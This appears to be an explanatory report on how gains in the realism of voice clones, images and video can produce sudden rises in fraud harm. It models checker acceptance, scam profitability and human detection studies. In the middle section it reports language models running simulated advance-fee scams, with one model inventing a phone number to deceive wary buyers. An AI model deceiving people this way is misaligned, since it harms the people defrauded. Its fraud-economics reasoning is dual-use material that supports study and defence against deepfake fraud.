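# When Better Fakes Become Harmful: Output Quality Thresholds in the Misuse of Generative AI

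## What a quality threshold for misuse is

In the misuse of generative AI, a quality threshold is a level of realism below which a fake mostly fails and above which it mostly works. Image, voice and video generators improve in small steps. Most of these steps matter little, but one may be enough for someone who needs a fake to pass as genuine. The evidence on how often this happens, and for which kinds of misuse, is patchy.

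Phone scams are an easy example to picture. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues placed fake scam calls without warning to 3,000 staff at Arizona State University during a week in March 2017. In one version, the caller claimed to be from the US tax authority, threatened a lawsuit and asked for the last four digits of the listener's Social Security number. One group of 300 got this message in a robotic, synthesised voice, and another 300 got the same words in a recorded human voice. The robotic voice may have tricked 2 people and the human voice 6, counting those who entered digits and did not later say they found the call unconvincing. Most calls went to voicemail, which kept both figures low, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

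A *voice clone* is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person in each pair got a scam call in the other's cloned voice, from what looked like a number they trusted. The people who got the calls found them highly persuasive. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues gave recordings or transcripts of scam calls to 4,100 US adults. Up to 36% said they would or might comply when the story was about a relative in distress, compared with 16.5% across all five kinds of scam.

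A better voice alone doesn't explain the difference between 2 in 300 and 36%. The calls from "relatives" also had a more moving story, and people answering a survey have no money at stake. Still, a robotic voice could hardly have passed for someone's sister, so at least one version of this fraud wasn't possible with synthetic voices until they sounded realistic.

### What the generators take in and produce

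Developers train a generator on a very large collection of pictures, recordings or clips. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a neural network, a web of simple processing units, until the network's output resembles the examples. Many image and video generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture that fits the request is left. People can use a generator without knowing how it works.

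An image generator makes a still picture from a written description. Many also accept photographs and can put a real person from a photograph into a new scene.

A voice generator turns text into speech. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, made their test calls with Play.ht, a commercial service that offers ready-made voices and controls for speed and expressiveness. They had to type each "uh" and "um" into the script because commercial systems did not add hesitations on their own. To clone a voice, the user also supplies a sample of it. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) says the sample can be less than 30 seconds long, while the computer scientist Siwei Lyu says in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that a few seconds are now enough. An older technique, voice conversion, takes a recording of one person talking and returns the same words in another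 person's voice.

Video generators accept more kinds of input. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) compares generating video from a written description, animating a still image, and "outpainting", which extends existing footage beyond its original frame. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1*, also produce sound. Others specialise in talking heads. According to its product page, ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* turns one photo and one audio clip into a video of the person speaking, blinking and gesturing. According to Lyu, recent video models represent a person's identity separately from their movements, which lets a user put the same gestures on any face.

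### Realism and likeness

The word "realistic" covers two qualities. An output has general realism if it could pass for a recording or photograph of somebody, and likeness if it could pass for a recording or photograph of one particular person.

Bhatti and colleagues tested general realism alone. Their synthetic voices did not copy any particular person, and 22 listeners could not reliably tell them from people reading the same scripts. That realism is all a scammer needs from a voice to pose as a bank clerk, since the victim does not know what the clerk should sound like. Similarly, a fake romantic partner on a dating site needs a face that looks like a photograph, and it is better for the scammer if the face belongs to no one.

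Impersonation needs likeness as well. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent almost a quarter of a million dollars to a fraudster after a call from a cloned voice. His boss's slight German accent convinced him, according to Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?* (2023). How much likeness is enough depends on the listener. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) reports that people picked out fake speech more easily when they knew the speaker well, and it gives the example of a grandchild whom the victim has not heard from in months. An approximate clone might be enough to impersonate that grandchild, but probably not the victim's husband or wife.

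### Fidelity, checkers and thresholds

*Fidelity* is how closely generated output matches a real recording or photograph in quality and, if it copies a real person, in likeness. The *checker* is the person or automated system that must accept the output as real for the misuse to work, such as an employee who transfers money or bank software that identifies customers by voice. Some misuse has no checker.

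The *perceptual threshold* is the level of fidelity at which a given group of people, under given conditions, falls below a chosen success rate at telling generated content from real. It therefore depends on the group, the conditions and the chosen rate. Participants in *Hello, It's Me* did better when they knew that some of the speech might be fake, so a warning alone moves the threshold. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes two experiments with 300 Scottish participants, from which the researchers argue that people who believe machines cannot manage regional speech are more likely to mistake a synthetic voice with a local dialect for a real person. Lyu's claim that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" concerns ordinary listeners in everyday settings. It does not establish whether a close relative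 or a bank's software would accept the same clone.

The *harm threshold* is the level of fidelity at which a particular misuse starts to cause substantial harm. Somebody has to decide what counts as substantial, because there is no natural cutoff.

The *harm curve* is the expected harm from one kind of misuse, plotted against measured fidelity. Each kind of misuse has its own curve, which may be steep in one place, gently sloping throughout, or flat. The curve is hard to observe directly because the tools also became cheaper and easier to use as fidelity rose. Heiding and colleagues think the main risk of AI phone scams today comes from the economics of automation rather than any new power to persuade. If they are right, losses could rise every year even if the harm curve, with cost held constant, is nearly flat.

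These three thresholds need not coincide, because a fake can do harm while people can still detect it. In the university phone experiment, the most successful call may have tricked 31 of 300 people, five times as many as the human tax official. It used a synthesised voice, but it also had a story about withheld pay and showed the name "W-2 Administration" (after the American payroll tax form) on the phone's screen. Presumably many listeners knew that a machine was talking and did not care, since employers do send automated messages. For that scam, any harm threshold is well below the perceptual one. Hurry can have the same effect, since someone scrolling on a phone may miss a clumsy fake photo that they would have spotted at once on a large screen.

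The harm threshold can also lie above the perceptual threshold for strangers. A voice clone that strangers cannot tell from a human voice is useless for impersonation if the one person it has to fool knows the real speaker well enough to notice the difference.

In some cases, no quality threshold separates harmless output from harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows how four image generators released between 2022 and 2025 responded to the same request, for a person in a university meeting room explaining how cells divide. The later pictures are far more lifelike, but even a flawless one harms nobody. The same publication points out that child sexual abuse material does harm even when everyone can see that it is AI-generated. Better fidelity may make that harm worse.

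### Quality from 2017 to late 2026

The word "deepfake", now used for any generated or altered media that shows a person or event as real when it is not, dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user of that name posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Early face swaps tended to flicker and to warp around the eyes and jawline. Still images of invented faces improved sooner because of generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and a second learns to detect which are fake. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that viewers in those years already often failed to tell such faces from photographs. Generated voices were good enough for the energy-firm fraud by 2019, and *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes "dramatic breakthroughs" in 2023, with cloning sold through low-cost commercial services.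 Pictures made from written descriptions went from obviously artificial in 2022 to close to photographic by the end of 2025. Video improved last. Lyu dates its big jump to 2025, when new models could keep a face stable from one frame to the next and the old flicker largely disappeared.

The broadest current assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce and which covers evidence published before December 2025. It finds that, overall, AI-generated content became harder to tell from real content during 2025. In one study it cites, listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. However, the report notes that output combining video, sound and text seems easier to detect than text or sound alone.

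Bengio and colleagues are much less certain about harm. They consider it well documented that AI-enabled scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery occur, and reported incidents involving generated content have increased greatly since 2021. But most of the evidence comes from incident databases, many victims are too embarrassed or afraid to come forward, and nobody has good figures for how common or severe the harm is. The evidence that fidelity rose and that harm occurs is solid, but it doesn't establish how much of the harm the higher fidelity caused.

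Research from November 2026 suggests that AI-generated still images of faces now do more than pass as real. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports that generated faces can look more authentic than photographs of real people, and that this bias is stronger in older adults. Nautilus' *What Goes on in Our Brains When We See an AI Face* (2026) notes that the mangled ears and extra teeth people used to laugh at are gone.

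Video quality is more uneven. Built-in sound is now standard and clips commonly run to 15–30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* recognised only 43% of the clips made from written descriptions but 79% of those made from a still image, so how a clip is made can matter a great deal. Professional video makers are more critical. In DoNews' November test of four leading models, *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, they complain that the lead character's face changes from one shot to the next, twirling noodles look obviously fake, and the Chinese characters on shop signs are gibberish.

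Whether a model is good enough for a misuse depends on the fidelity of the particular output that misuse requires. A model that is poor at making films can still be more than good enough for a scam that needs only one face, in one shot, for twenty seconds.

Researchers still need to establish whether harm rises sharply at some level of fidelity or only gradually. The cleanest test would attempt the same misuse at several levels of fidelity and change nothing else. The tax calls of 2017 came close, using one script with two voices, but two voices were too few to give an answer. The result will surely differ between misuses, so the cloned relative, the forged photograph, the faked video call and the rest each need to be tested separately. Timing is the hardest part, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know beforehand which checkers it will get past and what happens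 once it does. A steep rise that shows up only in crime figures is of little use for that decision.

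## How a gradual gain in quality can cause a sudden rise in harm

In a simple model, checkers accept better fakes more often, most misuse has to get past several checks, and fraudsters give up on schemes that lose money. Under these assumptions, harm can stay near zero through years of improvement in fidelity, then climb steeply with the small gains of one or two releases.

### One checker

Imagine a bank clerk who hears voice clones of gradually rising fidelity. She turns away nearly all of the worst ones and lets through nearly all of the best. In between, her acceptance rate probably follows an S-shaped curve, because people's answers in perception experiments usually change that way as a signal gets stronger. The logistic function is a standard formula for such a curve:

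a(f) = L / (1 + e^(−k(f − m)))

Here a is the acceptance rate and f is fidelity, on whatever scale the researcher uses. L is the rate the clerk approaches as the clones become perfect, which may be below 100% because a suspicious clerk sometimes turns away real customers. The midpoint m is the fidelity at which her acceptance rate reaches half of L. A larger steepness k means the rate rises over a narrower range of fidelity, and e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

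If the ceiling is 100%, raising the acceptance rate from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k units of fidelity, while doubling it from 10% to 20% takes only about 0.8/k, less than a fifth as much. Near the bottom of the curve, each equal gain in fidelity multiplies the acceptance rate by about the same factor, so the rate can double several times and still be low.

The value of k depends on the checker. A clerk's judgement varies with her mood and the noise on the line, so her acceptance rate rises more gradually as fakes improve. Software that compares a score with a fixed cutoff may have a much steeper curve. Acceptance also depends on how suspicious the checker is to begin with. Researchers measure skill at spotting fakes separately, as sensitivity (d′).

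The formula puts the acceptance rate of a very poor fake close to zero, which is wrong for some scams. The payroll call at Arizona State University worked well with a synthesised voice, so the curve for that scam would have to start well above zero.

### Several checks in a row

Most fraud has to get past more than one check. A cloned voice might need to satisfy a bank's voice-recognition software, then a clerk, then a supervisor. If the checks are independent, meaning that passing one makes passing the next neither more nor less likely, the acceptance rates multiply:

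p = a₁ × a₂ × a₃

The result, p, is the success rate of the whole attempt. If all three acceptance rates double, p rises eightfold. With five checks it would rise 32-fold. (The same arithmetic can make benchmark scores jump when a test gives credit only for getting every step right.)

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made a similar point about the victims of cybercrime in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), observing that a profitable victim often has to meet several conditions at once. An attack on someone's bank account may fail unless the person has money, runs vulnerable software, banks on the infected computer and holds an account from which money can move irreversibly. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) describes simulated fraud by language models on a social platform. To cause large-scale harm, the models had to attract attention in public and get the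 money transferred, as well as win over individuals in conversation.

Multiplication can overstate the effect of fidelity in two ways. First, some checks don't depend on realism. For example, a better voice clone doesn't change whether the victim's account has money in it. If fidelity affects only one check in three, doubling the acceptance rate there only doubles p. Second, the checks may overlap. A supervisor who listens for the same flaws as the clerk will mostly accept the same clones, and in the extreme case three checks are no harder to pass than one.

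### When an attempt starts to pay

A fraudster who wants money has a reason to try only if the average attempt makes a profit:

expected profit = p × V − c

V is the payoff from a success and c is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Suppose an attempt costs $5, a success brings in $2,000, and there are three independent checks. These figures and all those in the table are invented.

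| Acceptance rate at each check | Success rate (p) | Average takings per attempt | Average profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0125% | $0.25 | −$4.75 |
| 10% | 0.1% | $2 | −$3 |
| 13.6% | 0.25% | $5 | $0 |
| 20% | 0.8% | $16 | $11 |
| 40% | 6.4% | $128 | $123 |

If a fake has a 10% chance of passing each check, the fraudster loses $3 on an average attempt, but at 20% he gains $11. At 20%, each checker still rejects four out of five fakes, so anyone who tested the checkers one at a time might conclude that the fakes were not good enough to worry about.

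Suppose there are a million possible targets and every fraudster faces the same figures. When each checker's acceptance rate is below 13.6%, nobody tries, and losses are zero. Just above 13.6%, fraudsters try all million targets, about 2,500 attempts succeed, and the victims lose about $5 million. At 20%, losses reach $16 million. The harm threshold is at the break-even point, although no single checker's acceptance rate jumps there.

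Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sets out the same entry condition for financially motivated attacks: the average gain must exceed the cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use this condition to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite weak security. An attacker might occasionally get into a bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it earned.

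Entry is probably the hardest part of the model to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built from similar parts: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these quantities in one of the models. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

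The condition applies only to people motivated by money. Someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner or discredit a politician may go ahead even at a loss.

### The same jump without better fakes

A fall in cost can also make an attempt profitable. In the invented example, fakes that each checker accepts 10% of the time bring in an average of $2 per attempt. If the cost of an attempt falls from $5 to $1, the average result changes from a $3 loss to a $1 profit.

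Something similar happened in an experiment with phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click on a malicious link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent personalised emails to 101 participants. Emails by human experts got 54.2% of recipients to click, and fully automated ones got 53.8%. But the human experts needed about 30 minutes per email, and the AI needed one. Using US wages and a mid-range estimate of how many clicks lead to money, the researchers calculated that sending the human-written emails would lose $31.10 an hour, while sending the automated ones would make $65.70.

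The dollar figures are uncertain because the payoff of $136 per victim came from industry estimates, the share of clicks that pay came from legitimate marketing, and the calculation left out the time needed to turn a click into money. At the lowest estimate of that share, even the automated emails lost money at US wages. The experiment does support the finding that automation greatly reduced labour with almost no change in success.

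Short exchanges now cost very little to generate. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that generating one personalised email costs $0.002 to $0.004. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current language models play both the buyers and a seller who offers free patio furniture, then asks for a delivery fee in advance. Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents for each payment of $35 or $70. No real person took part, so the buyers may have paid far more often than people would, but the cost of running the conversations is real.

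### What smooths the curve

The jump from zero to $5 million depends on every victim having the same midpoint m and payoff V. In practice, these differ between groups of victims. Averaging many steep curves with different midpoints gives a gentler curve, though it is still S-shaped.

When the seller model complied, three of Squire's four types of simulated buyer paid in 87–92% of conversations. The fourth type, which wanted proof that the seller was a person who could be traced, paid in 21%. One seller model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this wary type, and the buyer paid in all 16. A single type of buyer can therefore switch from refusing to paying at nearly a single level of quality, while a mixed population responds more gradually.

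Fraudsters can also start with the people most likely to pay, so losses begin before the average target is profitable and grow as better fakes bring more people within reach. In Herley's 2012 model, this growth can be very steep, though it involves no sudden jump. He considers a fraudster who can usually tell a promising target from a hopeless one, and who gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If 1% of the population would pay when approached, the most profitable strategy defrauds 0.34% of the population. If 10% would pay, it defrauds 8.18%, so a tenfold increase in potential victims produces about 24 times as many actual ones. Where potential victims are much rarer and successes more lucrative, he finds that a tenfold change in potential victims can change the number of actual victims about a thousandfold.

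Fraudsters also break even at different points because their costs differ. Someone with few other ways to earn a living can accept a return that would not interest a well-paid programmer. Newcomers may also be less skilled. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes in its estimates that AI attracts less skilled people to the most demanding kinds of computer intrusion, and that most of them fail. Attempts would then rise faster than successes. The paper also warns that if attacks become fully autonomous, the number of attempts may depend on AI capability rather than the number of attackers.

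In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that criminals put off developing new attacks because the initial cost is large, and they find support for this in data on two million attack signatures. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues put the cost of building their phishing tool at about $16,120. At Russian wages and the middle estimate of how many clicks earn money, a fraudster would need about 10,200 targets to recover it. Getting the money out is another bottleneck, and better fakes do not speed up the recruitment of the "money mules" who pass on stolen funds. According to Herley's 2016 paper, criminals who steal bank passwords depend on these mules and can use each one only once or twice before the bank starts reversing the transfers.

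Banks then add checks, and people learn to ring back on a known number, so p falls again for fakes of the same fidelity. Defenders can also make attempts less profitable by planting decoys. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that pose as victims, waste scammers' time and collect details of the bank accounts the scammers use. In its simulations, scamming became unprofitable once decoys exceeded a certain share of targets. In the invented example, with 20% acceptance at each check, profit disappears when about 69% of targets are decoys. A smaller share should be enough if each decoy also causes the fraudster to lose a bank account.

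### When an implausible message works better

A fraudster does not always want a more convincing message. In 2012, Herley asked why so many fraudulent emails still mentioned Nigeria, which many readers associated with scams. On a website that catalogued such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34% named other West African countries.

He explains that sending the emails is almost free, but every reply begins a long correspondence that takes up the fraudster's time. That time is wasted on people who reply, become suspicious and drop out before they pay. The fraudster cannot see who is gullible, but an absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have backed out later. A more plausible email would attract more replies and eventually catch more victims, but it would make less money.

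In a second invented example, a plausible email brings 10,000 replies and 100 payments of $2,000, while an absurd one brings 200 replies and 40 payments. If each reply costs $50 to follow up, the plausible email loses $300,000 and the absurd one makes $70,000. If each costs $1, the plausible email makes $190,000 and the absurd one $79,800. The plausible email is more profitable once the cost per reply drops below about $12.

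The argument limits the model when follow-up takes a lot of work, few people will ever pay, and the sceptics drop out late. A better fake at first contact then gets more people past a check where the fraudster wants most of them to drop out. Better generators don't make him worse off, because he can keep sending the crude message, but harm may stay flat as quality improves over that range. The argument applies much less when the fake has to fool one chosen person, like the head of the British energy firm, or when the victim pays within minutes, because there is little later work to save.

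Herley inferred the strategy from the wording of the emails and did not test it on fraudsters. The evidence is better for his premise that labour makes fraudsters selective. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from gangs that build a friendship or romance with victims and then steer them into fake investments. Workers ask new contacts about their job, family and investments, and drop those who have little money or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes weeks. But the gangs filter by asking questions rather than by looking implausible, and they use polished personas and brief video calls with swapped faces.

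Cheap automated conversation weakens the reason for filtering. In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued that the work of persuading people had been the real limit on scams, and that language models would let one person run thousands of conversations at once. Squire's cost figures support this argument for scams that take only a few messages. Automation does not necessarily reduce success either. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a human and with a language model that they believed was human. At the end, 46% installed a harmless app at the model's request, compared with 18% at the human's request.

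The change was less complete for long scams when the interviews ended in 2025. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model, and that senior staff handled the final stage. As long as senior staff's time is scarce, fraudsters have reason to screen targets before passing them on. Decoys give fraudsters another reason to be selective, however little conversation costs.

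### A true threshold or a steep slope

At a true threshold, harm jumps from one level to another. On a steep slope it rises quickly, but closer measurement would still show intermediate values. In the worked example, the success rate rises smoothly, and the jump comes only from the fraudsters' decision to enter. A developer who kept a model's quality just below a threshold would prevent nearly all of the harm, but the same small reduction on a slope would prevent only part of it.

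If two levels of fidelity produce acceptance rates of 10% and 20%, the rate could have jumped or risen continuously, so researchers need to test closely spaced levels between the two. The choice of scale can also mislead, because fidelity has no natural unit. Stretching the scale can make any steep rise look gentle, but it cannot remove a true jump.

Researchers also need separate counts of attempts and successes. If the success rate rises smoothly while attempts shoot up from almost none, the jump in harm comes from people starting to attempt fraud. If attempts hold steady, any rise in harm comes from a higher success rate or larger losses per success. Annual fraud totals don't separate these causes. They also combine different groups of victims and fraudsters, so the total can rise smoothly even though each group may have a sharp threshold.

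Price changes would help separate the effect of fidelity from that of price. If a provider halves its price without altering the model and fraud jumps, fidelity cannot be the cause. Releasing a better model at the same price would test whether fidelity alone increases fraud. Researchers could also study what happens when a service shuts down or a bank tightens its checks, because harm might not fall back at the same point where it rose. Fraudsters who have already paid to build their tools may continue at a success rate that would have been too low to attract them at first.

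Measuring all of this takes many attempts because success rates are low. In the worked example, break-even lies between success rates of 0.1% and 0.8%. Researchers would need about 12,000 complete attempts at each level of fidelity to have an 80% chance of telling 0.1% from the break-even rate of 0.25%, at the usual 5% significance level. The university phone experiment had 300 calls per group. Testing each check separately would take far fewer trials, about 1,300 per check to distinguish 10% acceptance from 13.6%. But multiplying the acceptance rates gives the right success rate only if the checks are independent, and researchers would need at least some complete attempts to establish that.

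## Measuring whether people can tell real from generated

The acceptance rates in the model above have to come from experiments in which people judge real and generated items. Most researchers report detection accuracy, the share of all items that people label correctly. Accuracy depends both on how well people can tell real from generated items and on which answer they favour when unsure. An attacker gains when people are poor at telling the two apart, and also when they tend to answer "real" if unsure. Accuracy also varies with the test design, the items chosen and the people taking part.

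### One item, a pair or a staircase

In the simplest design, participants see one item at a time and label it real or generated. The 87 viewers in *Synthetic Realities* judged 36 clips this way, half of them generated, and were right 60% of the time. Most people who check for fakes outside a study also judge one item alone, as when a bank clerk hears a caller and has nothing to compare the voice with.

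Other researchers give participants a real and a generated item, together or one after the other, and ask them to pick out the fake. In *Real or Synthetic?*, Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested 36 observers this way, using video clips with sound. The observers reliably identified the generated content. They did best when they could see the picture and worst when they had only the sound. Using pairs largely removes the effect of general suspicion, because someone who thinks everything is fake still has to choose one. Pairs also make the task easier, so their scores are not comparable with those from single items.

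An adaptive staircase makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) explains that this shortens the test by keeping it close to the person's threshold. The slower alternative is to test each of a fixed set of levels many times. In *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), five observers made a total of 1,500 choices to cover 20 levels of image distortion.

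Either method locates a point on the psychometric function, the curve that relates performance to the strength of what people are trying to detect. *Learning to Observe* (2019) gives its general form:

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ) f(x)

Here x could be the visibility of an image's flaws or the time a person has to look at it. The function f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and γ is the success rate from guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally likely answers. The threshold is the value of x at which performance reaches a level the researcher chooses, often 75%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

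Staircase procedures are hard to use with image generators, because no one can generate an image that is exactly 5% more realistic. *MAME* (2025) used a staircase to find how far a generated image can depart from a reference image before people notice. The generated images did not always match the planned steps, so the researchers fitted the curve to the differences they actually obtained.

### Hits, false alarms and response bias

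Signal detection theory separates skill from bias. If generated items are the signal, a hit is a generated item that the participant labels "generated", and a false alarm is a real item that gets the same label. The acceptance rate for fakes is therefore 100% minus the hit rate.

The theory assumes that each item gives the viewer an impression of artificiality, which varies from item to item. On average the impression is stronger for generated items, and the viewer answers "generated" whenever it exceeds some cutoff. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions from generated and real items, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, give the standard formulas:

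d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0 and Z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. A positive c means the person tends to answer "real".

Suppose one viewer catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 30% of real items, while another catches 40% and flags 10%. Their d′ values are almost the same, 1.05 and 1.03. But the first viewer accepts 30% of fakes as real and the second accepts 60%, because the second needs stronger evidence before calling anything fake. Their accuracies differ by only five percentage points, at 70% and 65%.

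Two technical choices can mislead readers who compare studies. Z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so researchers often add 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items, as described in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). Some researchers also treat the human item as the signal, which reverses the sign of c, as in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*.

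### HYPE and its successors

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) began threshold testing for image generators with *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation). They wanted a standard human test to replace developers' improvised ones, and borrowed its design from vision research.

In the timed version, a paid online evaluator sees a countdown of three numbers, each shown for half a second, and then one image, real or generated. The first image stays up for 500 milliseconds. After each image, four scrambled patterns appear for 30 milliseconds each to stop the evaluator from studying an afterimage. The evaluator answers "real" or "fake" and learns whether the answer was right. Correct answers shorten the next exposure and mistakes lengthen it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Each evaluator completes three blocks of 150 images, half of them generated. The score is the most common exposure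 time in each block, averaged over the three blocks, so a higher score means more convincing images.

Zhou and colleagues say their staircase settles where people are right 75% of the time. But the step sizes they print, 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, would settle at 25% if the time changes after every answer. Steps of 30 up and 10 down would settle at 75%, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.

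Evaluators needed 439 milliseconds to tell real 64-by-64-pixel images of celebrities' faces from those generated by StyleGAN, the best of four generators, and 364 milliseconds for the runner-up. The two weakest both scored 100 milliseconds, the minimum, so the timed test could not rank them against each other.

The untimed version, HYPE∞, is much simpler. Each evaluator sees 50 real and 50 generated images and knows that the split is even. The score is the percentage of the 100 images that the evaluator gets wrong. HYPE∞ ranked the face generators in the same order as the timed test and also separated the bottom two, which scored 10.0% and 3.8%. Testing one model with 30 evaluators cost about $60, compared with $360 for the timed version.

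StyleGAN scored 50.7% on the small faces, where evaluators had almost no ability to tell its fakes from real photographs. They judged 62% of the fakes and 61% of the photographs to be real, so they leaned towards "real" for both. On faces of 1,024 pixels, StyleGAN's best score was 27.6%. Another generator, BigGAN, scored lower on other subjects, with about 20% for lemons and 2% for baseball players.

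HYPE's timed threshold is expressed as viewing time for a given generator. To find a perceptual threshold on the fidelity scale, researchers would hold the viewing conditions constant and vary the generator. Zhou and colleagues came close when they ran the untimed test on StyleGAN at three stages of training. StyleGAN's score rose from 29.5% to 45.9% and then 50.3%, but three points are too few to show the shape of the curve.

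*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described HYPE as slower and more expensive than automatic scoring, but suggested that human tests might matter more as generators improved. HYPE's untimed version has since had the more direct influence. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) adapted that version to 41 generators in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collecting 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 people. Diffusion models misled people most often on three of the four image collections and tied with adversarial networks on the fourth, which contained faces. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) returned to varying the viewing time in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, but used a simpler method, assigning one of five display times at random instead of running a staircase. Their website drew 50,444 participants.

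### What 62.5% accuracy means for an attacker

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 973 US adults recruited in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 silent, looping videos of everyday scenes, nine real and nine generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. The researchers had screened the generated videos for realism. Average accuracy was 62.5%, mean d′ was 0.66 and mean bias was 0.024, which is close to none.

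These figures are consistent with each other. An unbiased viewer's cutoff lies halfway between the two averages, so the viewer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, the inverse of Z. For a d′ of 0.66, that is Φ(0.33), or 63%. The slight lean towards "real" lowers the predicted hit rate to 62%, so about 38% of the generated clips should pass as real. Viewers caught 61.5% and accepted 38.5%.

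The lowest-scoring quarter of participants averaged 45% and the highest-scoring quarter 82%, but the underlying differences in skill are probably a good deal smaller than this gap suggests. Each participant judged only 18 clips, so luck alone would give people of identical ability a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 13.7 points.

An attacker can profit from fakes even when people detect them more reliably than the 50% of pure guessing, as in the 62.5% result. In the invented fraud with three checks, attempts broke even when each check accepted 13.6% of fakes, which corresponds to a detection accuracy of 86% if the checkers have no bias. If each checker accepted 38.5%, as Xue and colleagues' viewers did, 5.7% of attempts would succeed and the average profit would be $109. The dollar figure is only an illustration, because bank staff are not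 survey participants watching silent clips.

The false-alarm rate in this experiment was 37%, and a bank could not turn away that share of its real customers. Its checkers therefore need a strong response bias towards "real", which lets more fakes through at the same d′. The table gives the results that signal detection theory predicts.

| d′ | Accuracy, single items, no bias | Accuracy, pairs | Fakes accepted if the checker rejects 10% of real items | Fakes accepted if the checker rejects 1% of real items |
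|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.66 | 63% | 68% | 73% | 95% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 61% | 91% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 24% | 63% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 4% | 25% |

A checker with a d′ of 2 would achieve an impressive 84% accuracy in a laboratory. If the same checker must reject no more than one real customer in a hundred, it lets 63% of fakes through.

### Why a null result doesn't prove indistinguishability

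Researchers often test whether accuracy differs significantly from 50%. If it doesn't, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest ability, so the result alone doesn't show that people cannot tell real from generated content.

In the voice test in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 participants were right 53.95% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.64% to 55.27%), which is significantly better than chance. With only 15 participants and the same average and spread, the interval would have run from about 49% to 59%, and the result would not have been significant. A sample that small can miss a real ability to detect synthetic voices. The 22 listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment are likewise too few to establish that synthetic voices are indistinguishable from human ones.

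An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin within which any difference from chance would be too small to matter, say 45% to 55% accuracy. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the true accuracy could be 45% or lower and one of whether it could be 55% or higher, and concludes that performance is practically equivalent to guessing only if the data rule out both. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

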